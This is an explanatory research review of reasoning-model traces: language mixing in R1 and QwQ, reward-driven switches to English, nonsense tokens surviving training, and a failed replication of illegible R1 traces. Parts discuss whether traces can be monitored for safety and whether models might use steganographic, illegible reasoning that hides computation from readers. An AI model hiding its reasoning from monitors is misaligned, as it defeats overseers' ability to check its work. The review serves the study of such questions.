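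One study compared R1 and QwQ with ordinary chat models built on the same bases, adjusting for the problem and the length of the text. The share of traces containing questions followed by answers was 34.5 percentage points higher for R1 and 45.9 points higher for QwQ. For shifts of perspective, the share was 21.3 points higher for R1 and 37.8 points higher for QwQ. In R1, such behavior was more common on harder problems.

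R1's trace on a sentence-rewriting task, for example, includes an objection that a draft adds a word "which wasn't in the original", a reminder that "We should avoid adding new ideas", and a rejection of one suggestion with "Wait, that's not a word." These lines read like an argument between editors, but one editor revising a draft alone could produce them too. The judge's labels show that the text goes back and forth, which is compatible with either reading.

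DeepSeek also asked for conversational traces when it made R1, so some of the gap between R1 and the chat model may come from editing. Kim and colleagues have evidence that editing isn't the whole explanation. Conversational behavior increased when they trained small base models with rewards only for accuracy and format. When they strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise in a small R1 distill, the model's accuracy improved, so whatever produces the surprised wording seems to affect the reasoning, at least in that model.

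### The objection to reading traces as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that all these readings risk taking the wording too seriously. They accept that writing a trace improves a model's answers. But traces can look like human scratch work, with "hmm" and "aha!", without the words serving the same purposes as they do for people. A person says "aha" after a sudden change of mind, whereas they argue that a model has no such internal state to report, and that the only change at its next step is one more token to read.

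One concern is that the traces' resemblance to human reasoning gives users false confidence in the answers. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes that it is unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings until there is better evidence that they correspond to the model's internal computations.

Marjanović and colleagues, like DeepSeek itself, warn that R1's human-like patterns may come from its edited training data. They also found that R1's expressions of confidence did not reliably predict what it did next, because it kept re-examining claims it had just said it was sure of.

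The length of R1's traces only partly matched how hard people find a sentence. In one test, R1 read 114 sentences like "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion", which people tend to misread at first, along with easier versions. It usually wrote about 200 to 300 more tokens for the confusing version, and its traces were longer on the items that people more often got wrong. In a second test, it wrote over 1,000 more tokens on average for sentences such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which seem fine until one thinks about them. But even the ordinary versions in that test, such as one saying that more girls than boys graduated, often took around 1,000 tokens and sometimes about 3,000, though people understand them easily.

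The objection is persuasive against treating "aha" as proof of an insight or "I'm not super confident" as a confession. It would go too far if it implied that the words carry no information. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with a planted arithmetic error, and checking whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. They summarized the results with a standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases:

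d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often "wait" followed an error, the false-alarm rate is how often it followed correct work, and z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 would mean the word followed errors and correct work equally often.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct work | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
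| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

In this model, "wait" was a useful sign of an error and became a better one with training, although it also followed a quarter of the correct solutions. The test covers only planted arithmetic mistakes. It also doesn't show whether the model experiences doubt, since a model could detect errors without experiencing it.

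## Experiments on why traces mix languages and whether it helps

Researchers have considered three main explanations for why Chinese characters appear in reasoning traces. The model may fall back on the languages that dominated its pretraining. Switching languages may help the model reach correct answers, so outcome-based reinforcement learning reinforces the switching. Or the stray words may have no effect on the answer and persist because no reward discourages them. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model.

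"Language mixing" can also mean either alternating between languages within a trace or writing the whole trace in a language other than the prompt's. If a model answers Hindi questions more accurately when it reasons entirely in English, that shows English works better for this model, but it isn't evidence that alternating between languages helps.

### Which prompts lead to mixing

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, collected traces from R1, its six distilled models, QwQ-32B, three Qwen3 models and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They used logic puzzles in six languages, in which each of two to eight characters either always lies or always tells the truth, and multiple-choice questions in 15 languages on 18 subjects. A program identified the language of each line, and the researchers measured mixing as entropy:

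H = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

Here p(l) is the share of lines in language l, averaged over all the traces for a given kind of question. With logarithms to base 2, a set of traces that is half Hindi and half English scores 1, and an all-English set scores 0, even if every prompt was in Hindi. The measure also gives the same score to 100 traces that each switch languages halfway as to 50 traces in Hindi and 50 in English, because it measures the variety of languages a model uses, which is not quite the same as switching within a trace.

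When the prompt was in English or Chinese, the models mostly reasoned in that language. When it was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, the traces mixed languages more, usually by adding English or Chinese, though the final answers mostly stayed in the prompt's language. Mixing also increased with difficulty. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, language entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics.

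The traces varied more in language on science and mathematics questions than on other subjects, even though the models' accuracy suggests those questions weren't consistently harder. Part of that gap could be measurement error, because programs have difficulty identifying the language of a line full of symbols and Latin-letter terms.

The Llama model's average entropy on the puzzles rose from 0.07 to 0.23 after distillation. DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language traces out of the training examples and didn't apply reinforcement learning to the distilled models, so a reward for right answers can't have directly caused the increase. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples mostly in English and Chinese taught the models to rely on those languages, although DeepSeek hasn't published the breakdown by language.

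In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted switches between Chinese and English, ignoring formulas and variable names, on the same 500 MATH problems in both languages.

| Model | Chinese problems with a switch | Average switches per Chinese problem | English problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.0% |
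| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.4% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.0% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.0% |

The switching ran almost entirely in one direction, from Chinese into English, which suggests that English was the models' default language for mathematics.

DeepSeek never published how often R1-Zero switches languages, and the rate in the R1-Zero row is surprisingly low. R1-Zero switched on fewer problems than R1, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 to keep to one language. R1-Zero's switches were longer, however, and 0.82% of its tokens were outside the prompt's language, compared with 0.38% for R1. Li and colleagues always had the models pick the most likely token, which they suggest may explain the conflict with DeepSeek's account.

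Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the training stage that triggers language mixing, since QwQ and R1 switch languages much more than the chat models. They call the claim preliminary because the models also differ in their other training stages. R1-Zero does not fit the conclusion, since it had the most direct form of this reinforcement learning but switched about as rarely as the chat models.

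### Confining a trace to one script

Wang and colleagues tested whether the language of a trace affects accuracy by blocking every token outside a chosen script while the model wrote its trace, then letting it answer freely. They ran this test on the logic puzzles with three distilled models of 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models.

| Prompt | No limit | Prompt's own script | Latin only | Han (Chinese) only | Latin and Han |
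|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |

The effects were largest for Hindi. Limiting traces to Hindi's own script nearly eliminated correct answers, while limiting them to Latin script raised accuracy well above the unrestricted level. For these models, English is the language most likely to replace Hindi under the Latin-script limit, although that limit doesn't guarantee English.

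Some of the gain, but not all of it, may have come from more traces reaching an answer. When its script was not restricted, the 70-billion-parameter model failed to reach an answer on about a quarter of the Hindi puzzles, and each failure counted as wrong. If all of those traces had ended in correct answers, its accuracy would have risen from 33% to about 59%, still below the 71% it reached with Latin script.

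These results count against the idea that alternating between languages is useful in itself. If it were, models allowed to use both Latin and Han script should have outscored models limited to the better of the two. On average they did worse in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and about the same in the other languages. The exception is the 32-billion-parameter model on Arabic prompts, which scored 81% when it could use Arabic and Han script, compared with 49% for Latin alone and 45% for Han alone. The other two models scored 31% and 38% with that combination, so the result would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

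The full R1 had much less room to improve, since it already solved between 88% and 100% of the Hindi puzzles at each level of difficulty without any limit on script. Wang and colleagues didn't run the script experiment on R1 or evaluate R1-Zero, so the large gains for Hindi apply only to the smaller distilled models.

### What the hidden layers suggest

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and only the last one determines the next word. The logit lens is a technique that converts an intermediate layer's state into the word the model would produce if processing stopped there. Wang and colleagues used it to record the script of the top-ranked word at each layer.

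For Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated the 70-billion-parameter model's layers, and Hindi's script appeared only in the last few. Latin script was more common on harder puzzles, both inside the model and in its traces. Across the seven difficulty levels, the correlation between a script's share in the layers and its share in the traces ranged from 0.717 to 0.996 for Arabic prompts and from 0.884 to 0.935 for Hindi.

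This fits the explanation from pretraining, since the model seems to work largely through English-like states before it writes Hindi. But the correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on seven points, and two quantities that both change steadily with difficulty will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The final layers also have to resemble the trace because they produce it. To show that the internal preference causes the switch, researchers would have to change the internal state and see whether the language of the trace also changed.

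### Blocking the switch into English

Li and colleagues tested QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages more than any other model they counted. They gave it 500 MATH problems in Chinese and blocked English words throughout the response. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 85.0%, a difference of about 28 problems that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance exam, the model did better when they restricted it to Chinese.

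The drop on MATH is the most direct evidence that switching languages helps. This model did better on these problems with access to English than without it, but that doesn't show that mixing languages is better than reasoning in a single one.

Chinese may simply have been the model's weaker language for those problems. When Li and colleagues gave it the same problems in English, it got its best MATH score, 92.6%, and switched languages on only 0.6% of them. The entrance-exam result fits this explanation. Banning English helped on the exam problems, and the model did better on them in Chinese than in English (87.7% against 84.3%), probably because its training text contained similar problems in Chinese.

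The block may also lower accuracy by itself, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model gives "Cauchy" a probability of 95% and the Chinese name 1%. Blocking English forces it to choose among continuations it would rarely have written, and every later step builds on that choice. Li and colleagues could have estimated this effect by blocking equally likely Chinese words and measuring the drop in accuracy. The improvement on the entrance exam shows that the block isn't always harmful overall, but it doesn't show how much the block itself lowered accuracy on MATH.

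Some of the switches are also formatting habits. QwQ-32B-Preview often wrote "wait a minute" or "Final Answer" in English in the middle of Chinese text, and Li and colleagues suggest it may have learned these phrases from fine-tuning examples. Blocking English removes these familiar cues for checking or finishing, which could hurt performance even if Chinese cues would have worked just as well after different training.

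Other switches are more plausibly useful. In a Chinese sentence about division by zero, the model wrote the English word "undefined", which takes one token, while the two Chinese candidates take two each and are more ambiguous. It also used English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division". On difficult problems it sometimes switched entirely to English after getting stuck, and often still failed. Mixing therefore rises with difficulty partly because hard problems produce more failed attempts, just as they produce longer traces.

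### Choosing the switches

If some language switches help and others hurt, a system that picks the right ones should beat both free mixing and a single language. Li and colleagues built such a system. At thousands of positions, they had QwQ-32B-Preview finish its response with and without a switch, and recorded whether the final answer changed. They then trained a probe, a small network, to predict a switch's effect from the model's internal state, and used its predictions to block or force switches.

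On the entrance-exam problems, 76% of the 2,670 recorded switches made no difference to whether the answer was right, 14% made it right and 10% made it wrong. Changing almost any word can alter the rest of a long trace, so one would expect some answers to change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong even if language had no effect. The gap between 14% and 10% is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the 14% alone.

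The probe raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH and 2.92 points on the entrance-exam problems. Each test used a fifth of the problems, so the entrance-exam gain, averaged over five random splits, is less than one problem out of about 24. On the 30-problem AIME, a probe trained on the entrance exam gained 3.33 points, which is one problem, and a probe trained on MATH gained nothing. Most of the results are gains, but they are too small to establish that well-chosen mixing beats the best single language.

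### How rewards for right answers can change a trace's language

The reward's role is easier to see during training than by blocking tokens in a finished model. An invented example shows how GRPO could favor English without any reward for it. Suppose a model attempts a Ukrainian question eight times. Six attempts are in Ukrainian, and three of them are right. The other two are in English, and both are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The English attempts average +0.77 and the Ukrainian ones −0.26, so training makes English more likely.

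*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes this process in real training runs and calls the result cross-lingual collapse. The researchers translated GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, into Chinese, Korean, Ukrainian, Thai and Japanese, then used GRPO to train three small chat models on one language at a time. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and the share of the trace's words that are in the prompt's language, before and after training.

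| Language | Model | Accuracy | Words in the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | OLMo2-1B | 25.5% → 59.8% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| Chinese | Llama-3.2-3B | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Chinese | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 62.1% → 63.4% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Korean | OLMo2-1B | 6.6% → 46.5% | 93.7% → 14.3% |
| Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% → 61.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% |
| Korean | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 38.7% → 42.2% | 96.7% → 94.3% |
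| Ukrainian | OLMo2-1B | 7.4% → 45.2% | 75.8% → 0.3% |
| Ukrainian | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Ukrainian | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

OLMo2, trained mainly on English, switched to English from every other language. The other two models usually stayed in Chinese and Korean. In its Ukrainian run, the Llama model switched to English between steps 100 and 250, when its accuracy also jumped.

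Training on harder problems could make a previously stable model shift away from Korean. Qwen-2.5-1.5B still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 training steps on GSM8K. When the researchers added harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.5%. Accuracy on MATH problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%, though practice on harder mathematics may account for much of that gain.

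Two of the explanations apply together in these runs, since pretraining made English the stronger language and the reward then favored whatever worked. But the final traces are mostly English, so the gain again comes from replacing one language with another, not from alternating between them. English also wasn't always necessary. The Llama model gained 17.1 points in Ukrainian after switching to English, and it gained almost as much in Thai, 16.3 points, while still writing 84.1% of its words in Thai.

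Li and colleagues report a similar trend for actual mixing. As a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distill was trained further on mathematics in English, the share of its responses with at least one switch between languages rose from 25% to 100% across checkpoints. They write that mixed responses consistently scored higher, but in their own figures for step 1,200, mixed responses averaged 0.555 and single-language ones 0.611. Their percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests they may have used as few as 64 responses per checkpoint. By step 1,800 every response was mixed, so there were no single-language responses for comparison.

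### The price of keeping the prompt's language

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tested a language reward modeled on the one DeepSeek used for R1. Adding it to the Llama model's Ukrainian run almost completely prevented the collapse, but also made the accuracy gain smaller, by an amount the paper describes as modest. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, the same kind of reward raised the Qwen model's share of Korean words from 71.6% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 31.0%. That loss is negligible, and both scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

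They also tried making the sampling less random during training, with no language reward. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 kept 81.2% of the words in Ukrainian, and accuracy on GSM8K reached 65.6% instead of 70.9%. The model kept about two-thirds of the improvement on GSM8K, but less than a fifth on the harder MATH problems. Less random sampling also limits the search for good solutions in any language, so avoiding English doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy.

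The accuracy lost by keeping a model to one language seems to depend on the method. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) compares several ways of teaching a model to reason in ten languages. Fine-tuning on all ten together, along with English, kept 95% to 100% of traces in the prompt's language on three benchmarks, with accuracy within a few points of the most accurate alternative, which averaged the weights of separately trained specialist models. The merged model kept to the prompt's language in only 17% to 59% of cases, because averaging canceled what each specialist had learned about when to use its language, and the model fell back on English.

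This is good evidence for the explanation from pretraining, because the merged model was not rewarded for English during merging, yet English remained when the other habits weakened. It also means that the losses from blocking tokens may overstate how much a model trained to use a single language would lose.

### Nonsense that training leaves in place

Supporting the remaining explanation requires a case in which strange text survives even though it doesn't help. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of the research program SPAR, deliberately produced one. The team applied GRPO to the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1 distills on mathematics problems, varying the temperature, the length budget and the penalty for drifting from the original model.

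Temperature had the clearest effect. At a temperature of 1.5, a token that was 1,000 times less likely than another becomes only 100 times less likely, since the odds are raised to the power 1/1.5. Because there are many thousands of unlikely tokens, some begin to appear. When the team combined this temperature with a small bonus for unpredictable output, accuracy on GSM8K rose or held steady in several runs, while the traces filled with scraps of code, Thai, Korean and Chinese.

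In one trace, the model works out how many weeks of babysitting will pay for an 800-dollar phone after a 240-dollar trade-in. The steps "$800 - $240 = $560" and "$560 / $80 = 7 weeks" are readable, but the text between them is nonsense. A program would count this as language mixing, as it would the stray Chinese programming tutorial in R1's trace.

Such text can persist because training reinforces every token of a trace that reaches the right answer. Some of the same odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate training runs, so the drift wasn't entirely random. On a larger set of problems, a model trained at a temperature of 1.5 without the bonus kept producing some nonsense even at an ordinary sampling temperature of 1.0.

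Rewarding the model for drifting, instead of penalizing it, often led it to solve the problem in clear English and then add hundreds of repeated symbols. At a temperature of 0.3, the same pressure often left the traces fully readable. Random sampling seems to produce the strange text that training can then reinforce, much as it produced the English attempts in the Ukrainian run.

Length budgets didn't produce a useful private shorthand. With budgets of 10 and 500 tokens in the same run, the model used about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and got 86.5% right, compared with 88.8% on the 500-token problems. After longer training on a 50-token budget, the model learned to hit 50 tokens and mostly stopped calculating. In one trace, it wrote "The result is 14 meters" twice, and the answer was wrong.

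From reading the traces, the SPAR team concludes that the nonsense had no apparent function, because the necessary steps were always readable. A stronger test, which the team proposes but didn't run, would be to train one copy of a model on the original traces and another on the same traces with the nonsense deleted, then compare their accuracy. The team also calls the temperature of 1.5 somewhat unrealistic. The runs therefore show that useless text can survive training, but not that this explains the Chinese in R1's traces.

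### How the explanations compare

Pretraining best explains which language a model switches to. Models from several developers switched to English, mostly from languages in which they were weaker, and they did so after distillation and merging as well as after reinforcement learning. Pretraining alone doesn't explain why the Llama model wrote mostly Ukrainian until step 100 and almost none by step 250. The reward better explains this shift, because a change in sampling that kept English attempts rare also kept the model in Ukrainian.

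The evidence that alternating languages helps is much weaker. *x1* (2026) studies a model trained to choose its thinking language, and looks at responses in which the model made no explicit change of language. On a set of grade-school problems, responses with more mixing than before had a net benefit of 0.26%, compared with 0.21% for those with less. That difference is tiny, and because the study did not control the amount of mixing, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

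A model can benefit from mixed-language training examples without mixing languages much in its own traces. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) compares training on the same verified solutions in English, in translation, and in English with terms from the target language. On medium-difficulty problems in Korean and Chinese, a Qwen model trained on the mixed version was more accurate than one trained on the translations. The traces of the model trained on the mixed version were still almost entirely in English, with only 1–2% of the text in Korean or Chinese.

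DeepSeek's test of its language reward is consistent with both a small benefit from mixing languages and harmless drift. Li et al. and Wang et al. both cite the test as a sign that mixing helps, but the only visible drop in performance with the reward was the small one on coding problems. On mathematics problems, the 7B model's growing use of other languages looks more like harmless drift, which the accuracy reward would not correct.

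## Legibility scores for open models, and the replication that failed to reproduce them

Arun Jose (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ sometimes wrote passages that barely resembled human language, then gave a readable final answer. The result for R1 came up repeatedly in debates about whether researchers could monitor models by reading their traces. In April 2026, another researcher ran the same test on R1 with a different company hosting the model, and the illegible passages disappeared.

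### How Jose scored the traces

Jose used very difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond and made them harder by removing the answer choices. He tested 14 models. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six of Anthropic's Claude models. He classed DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1 as non-reasoning models, although the distilled models also write traces.

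He split each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters, usually five to ten per trace, and had GPT-4o score each chunk for illegibility, with 1 meaning easy to read. The excerpts below come from R1's work on a question about how many products form when a benzene compound reacts with a strong base.

| Illegibility | Excerpt from R1's trace |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how many organic products are formed" |
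| 3 | "Wait, perhaps people are thinking that elimination gives benzyne" |
| 5 | "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2" |
| 7 | "sending guilty ethan Benzyne A bridges C1 and C6" |
| 8 | "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" |

A reader can still follow the chemistry in the chunk that scored 5, although it mentions a Finnish composer partway through. Jose considers text that scores above 5 difficult to monitor, but the chunk that scored 8 still contains the model's answer, 2, between unrelated words.

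R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78 and the two distilled models about 3.3. All six Claude models stayed legible. Traces usually began clearly and became less legible toward the end, and harder questions produced more illegible text. These may be the same pattern, since harder questions also tend to produce longer traces.

Jose attributed the illegible text to reinforcement learning, mainly because DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base as R1, almost never produced any. Model size didn't explain it. He also doubted that the cause was a loss of coherence over long texts, because the models wrote legibly again as soon as they began the final answer. But the comparison with DeepSeek-V3 isolates the effect of training only if the hosting companies ran both models correctly.

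### Making QwQ answer early

Jose then tested whether QwQ needed its illegible text. He cut each trace at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, gave QwQ the legible part before the cut as its own reasoning, and made it answer immediately. QwQ gave 36% more wrong answers this way. When he let it continue reasoning instead, it often wrote at least as much again.

The same result can look much larger when stated as a loss of accuracy, depending on how many questions QwQ normally gets right. Suppose it normally gets 40 out of 100 right. If wrong answers rise by 36%, from 60 to about 82, it gets only 18 right, so accuracy falls by more than half. If it normally got 80 right, the same rise would leave it with about 73, a loss of less than a tenth. The starting scores are invented, and the calculation treats 36% as a relative increase, which Jose's post doesn't specify.

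Jose concluded that the illegible text was useful to the model. A commenter on his post objected that the cut also removes any sensible text that comes later. In an invented example, a model adds 17, 25 and 38 by writing "17 + 25 = 42. Lantern lantern. 42 + 38 lantern = 80." Cutting at the first "lantern" also removes the second addition, so the model may get the sum wrong even if "lantern" did nothing.

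Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters, which removes less of the readable text around the cut, and got similar results. This doesn't answer the objection, because he still discarded all the text after the cut, including any that was readable. The commenter suggested having another model delete only the nonsensical words. Jose replied that models are bad at picking them out, and that he had asked a Claude model to explain one garbled passage and it was confused.

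Forcing an early answer can also lower a model's performance because the situation is unfamiliar. Caleb Biddulph, another commenter, described a model he had trained to make biased decisions about loan applications. Its performance fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when he had it answer immediately, and he thinks the unfamiliar prompt caused the drop. Jose could have estimated this effect by cutting fully legible QwQ traces at similar points and measuring how many more answers were wrong.

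Both commenters proposed a better experiment in which the illegible text is removed from a set of traces and the model is fine-tuned on what is left, to see whether it does as well as before. Fine-tuning would let the model adapt to the shorter traces. The first commenter gave a 90% probability that performance would drop by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for very illegible traces, but a smaller one than he had found by cutting them short. He had considered running such an experiment but never got around to it.

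### Comparing traces for the same question

Jose also sampled 100 QwQ responses to each of 100 questions and checked whether, within each question, the more legible traces led to correct answers more often. The correlation was positive on some questions and negative on others, and averaged 0.061, which corresponds to less than 0.4% of the variation in correctness.

This is compatible with the result of the cutting experiment. A model may need the second half of a trace to finish a calculation, but might finish it equally well whether the prose is clear or garbled. The correlation is therefore evidence against the idea that illegible text is a better way to reason, but not against the idea that the model does useful work somewhere in the illegible part.

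### Three explanations for illegible text

One of the three explanations Jose considered is that the nonsense is a meaningless by-product of unstable training. He rejected the strong form of this explanation because QwQ did worse without the illegible text, but it remains possible given the objections to the cutting experiment. The explanation also has some support from *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, in which training at a high temperature filled traces with nonsense but left the necessary steps readable.

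Jose's preferred explanation was vestigial reasoning, a term he took from Biddulph. Reinforcement learning strengthens every token in a successful trace, so a model could come to rely on tokens that carry no information about the problem as cues for its next step. He also cited research in which models improved when training ignored the most predictable 80% of tokens. The remaining tokens often connect one line of reasoning to another. Strong training might focus on them and neglect the words in between, which could then degrade.

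Biddulph objected that he had used "vestigial" for tokens that are useless to the trained model. On his view, removing them may still hurt performance, but only because the model normally works with them present. The disagreement matters for monitoring because a reader who skips the odd tokens loses nothing if they are just familiar clutter, but misses part of how the model works if they trigger useful computation.

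The remaining explanation is steganography, by which Jose meant that the model has learned to compress information or to reason in concepts that don't translate into ordinary language. He thought this unlikely because such a code should have made illegible traces more accurate than legible ones, and the correlation didn't show that. The Claude models also performed very well with readable traces, though he noted that they may have had less of this kind of training.

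If illegible text gives a model no advantage, training the model to write clearly should barely reduce its accuracy. However, Jose warned that such training might make traces look better in other ways without changing the reasoning behind them. OpenAI had a similar concern when it decided not to penalize gpt-oss's traces.

All three explanations assume that the gibberish was R1's and QwQ's own. For R1, that assumption turned out to be the weak point.

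### The R1 test on another company's servers

R1 is too large for most researchers to run themselves, so they usually pay an inference provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers. Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many such providers. All the requests for his main R1 results went to one provider, Targon.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist writes that Jose's examples were surprising. R1's traces on GPQA questions were normally long but fluent, while the examples looked like "token soup", words that might have been picked almost at random from the model's vocabulary. They also seemed quite different from the odd words that OpenAI's o3 repeats in its traces. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1 produced token soup when a provider had set it up incorrectly.

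A fault of this kind could also explain why the traces got worse as they went on. One wrong word makes the next more likely to be wrong, so errors can build up over thousands of tokens. The readable final answers are harder to explain this way, since faulty setups can garble answers too, according to nostalgebraist.

Jose had seen R1 write legibly through some providers, but he remembered those as the ones offering a quantized version. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which can make it less accurate. If he was right, the legible R1 might have been the less accurate version. The settings in his published code suggest otherwise. They list Targon's version as fp8, a format with 8 bits per number, and Novita, the provider in the rerun, also used fp8.

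nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on his first 100 questions, again with three responses per question and GPT-4o as the judge. At first, OpenRouter sent some requests to Novita and others to Microsoft's Azure. Many of the Azure responses had no final answer, apparently because they reached the length limit during the trace, so nostalgebraist started again using only Novita.

| R1 on GPQA Diamond | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
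|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Score of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Score of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Targon column is calculated from Jose's published data. His paper reports the same average but has 29.4% of responses scoring 7 or more, a figure that nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce from any of the published runs. In the rerun, no responses scored 7 or more on either count.

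No Novita trace scored above 5. GPT-4o criticized the worst ones for repetition, unclear phrasing and chemical notation that would be hard for a non-chemist to follow. Those traces rank with the sentence about Sibelius on Jose's scale, but they contain no gibberish.

### Why the wrong answers point to a fault

The difference in legibility can't show which company ran R1 properly, because Novita might have suppressed a real tendency of the model. The accuracy scores help because both companies were supposed to be running the same weights. A faulty setup can easily make a model less accurate but is unlikely to make it more accurate. Unless Novita was secretly running a better model, its more accurate R1 is probably closer to the one DeepSeek released.

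The gap was widest on the questions where Jose's traces had been least readable. For questions with an average illegibility of 7 or more on Targon, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. If the gibberish had been a private language that helped R1 reason, removing it should have made R1 worse on these questions.

The overall accuracy gap is less decisive. Most of it comes from answers that moved from incorrect to partially correct. Fully correct answers rose by only 3.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 300 responses from each provider. The 11.5-point drop in incorrect answers is much less likely to be chance, since a difference that large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand if all the responses were independent. Three answers to the same question aren't fully independent, so the true probability is somewhat higher.

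DeepSeek no longer serves R1 itself, so nobody can compare either provider with the developer's setup. The accuracy gap is the best available substitute for that comparison. Together with the complete absence of gibberish, it makes a fault at Targon by far the most likely explanation.

### What Jose conceded and what he defends

Jose accepted the main criticism in a reply to nostalgebraist. He found it "pretty convincing" that bad inference setups had contaminated his results, and said his paper didn't properly support some of its claims. He thought he should have tested how capable each provider's version of R1 was instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. Others had also told him that GPT-4o gave high illegibility scores to some traces that were readable but hard to follow, though he considered this a smaller problem.

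He still defends the two experiments in which he cut QwQ's traces short and compared 100 responses per question. He believes the QwQ results depend less on the provider, but he isn't confident. He now thinks he should have published some of the results as a "mildly interesting blogpost".

Jose also disputed how much the accuracy gap shows. Illegible reasoning could help a model more than no reasoning, even if legible reasoning would help it most. In that case, a monitor would still miss something the model was using. nostalgebraist agreed with the distinction and claimed only that the gibberish was no better than legible reasoning. The stronger claim, that the Targon gibberish did nothing for R1, was a hunch that the rerun hadn't tested.

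### Judges that disagree

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes a separate attempt to reproduce Jose's results, which also found no gibberish in R1's traces. In the least readable trace, which scored 5, R1 works through a four-step organic chemistry synthesis and goes back and forth for pages about which side of a ring each group attaches to. The trace is exhausting to read, but it is written in ordinary sentences.

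This attempt also used Novita, so it confirms the rerun but doesn't test another provider. It does rule out the possibility that the scores differed because OpenAI had changed GPT-4o since Jose's study. When the researcher had GPT-4o score Jose's original R1 traces again, the results were largely the same.

For QwQ, Jose's code again produced high illegibility scores, possibly higher than his original scores. Other judge models given the same traces and instructions disagreed substantially with GPT-4o and with each other, so reproducing the high scores didn't settle how illegible QwQ's traces are.

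GPT-4o seems to have penalized QwQ for at least two readable habits, one of which was switching to Chinese. The researcher had GPT-4o-mini translate the foreign passages in a random sample of QwQ traces with non-Latin characters, and it judged that almost all of them made sense in context. Yet traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score, and GPT-4o often mentioned the change of language when explaining such scores.

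QwQ apparently switched to Chinese far more often here than on the English mathematics problems that Li and colleagues gave it. Those problems were easier than GPQA's, and the sampling was less random. Either difference could have contributed to the gap, as could the provider's settings.

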